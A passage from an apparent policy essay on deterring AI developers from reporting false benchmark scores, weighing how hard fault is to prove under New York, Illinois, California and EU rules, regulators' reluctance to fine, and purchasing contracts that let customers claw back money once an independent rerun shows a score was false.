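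A failed rerun doesn't prove that a developer lied, as the o3 case shows, and all three state laws protect statements made in good faith. The New York and Illinois exemptions also require the statement to have been reasonable, so a developer that sincerely believed the result of a careless test could still be liable there. The EU can punish negligence too.

Difficulty in proving fault can be treated as a loss of detection power. If the authorities could prove fault in only half of the cases that reruns exposed, and the developer kept its gain in the rest, the rerun rate required at the EU's maximum fine would double to 13%. If developers filed their full set-up with the report, as suggested earlier, there would be fewer innocent explanations for a gap between the reported and rerun scores. A checker can also correct the published score without accusing anyone. The developer then loses any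 further gain from the false score, and any dispute over intent affects only the fine.

Regulators may not want to fine anyone, perhaps because they fear a long court case or worry about harming a company that their government wants to succeed. There have been no fines under the new laws so far, although California's lawsuit suggests that at least one attorney general is willing to take on a leading developer. I think this is the most serious objection, because a penalty that no one expects counts as zero in the formula, however large a fine the statute allows.

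It is also a reason to have parties other than regulators impose some of the penalty. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write auditing requirements into their purchasing rules. A purchasing contract could go further and let the customer cancel or claim money back once a checker confirms that a reported score was false. For a developer with $50 million to gain, the threat of losing contracts worth $150 million in profit would bring the required rate to about 31%, even if no regulator imposed a fine.
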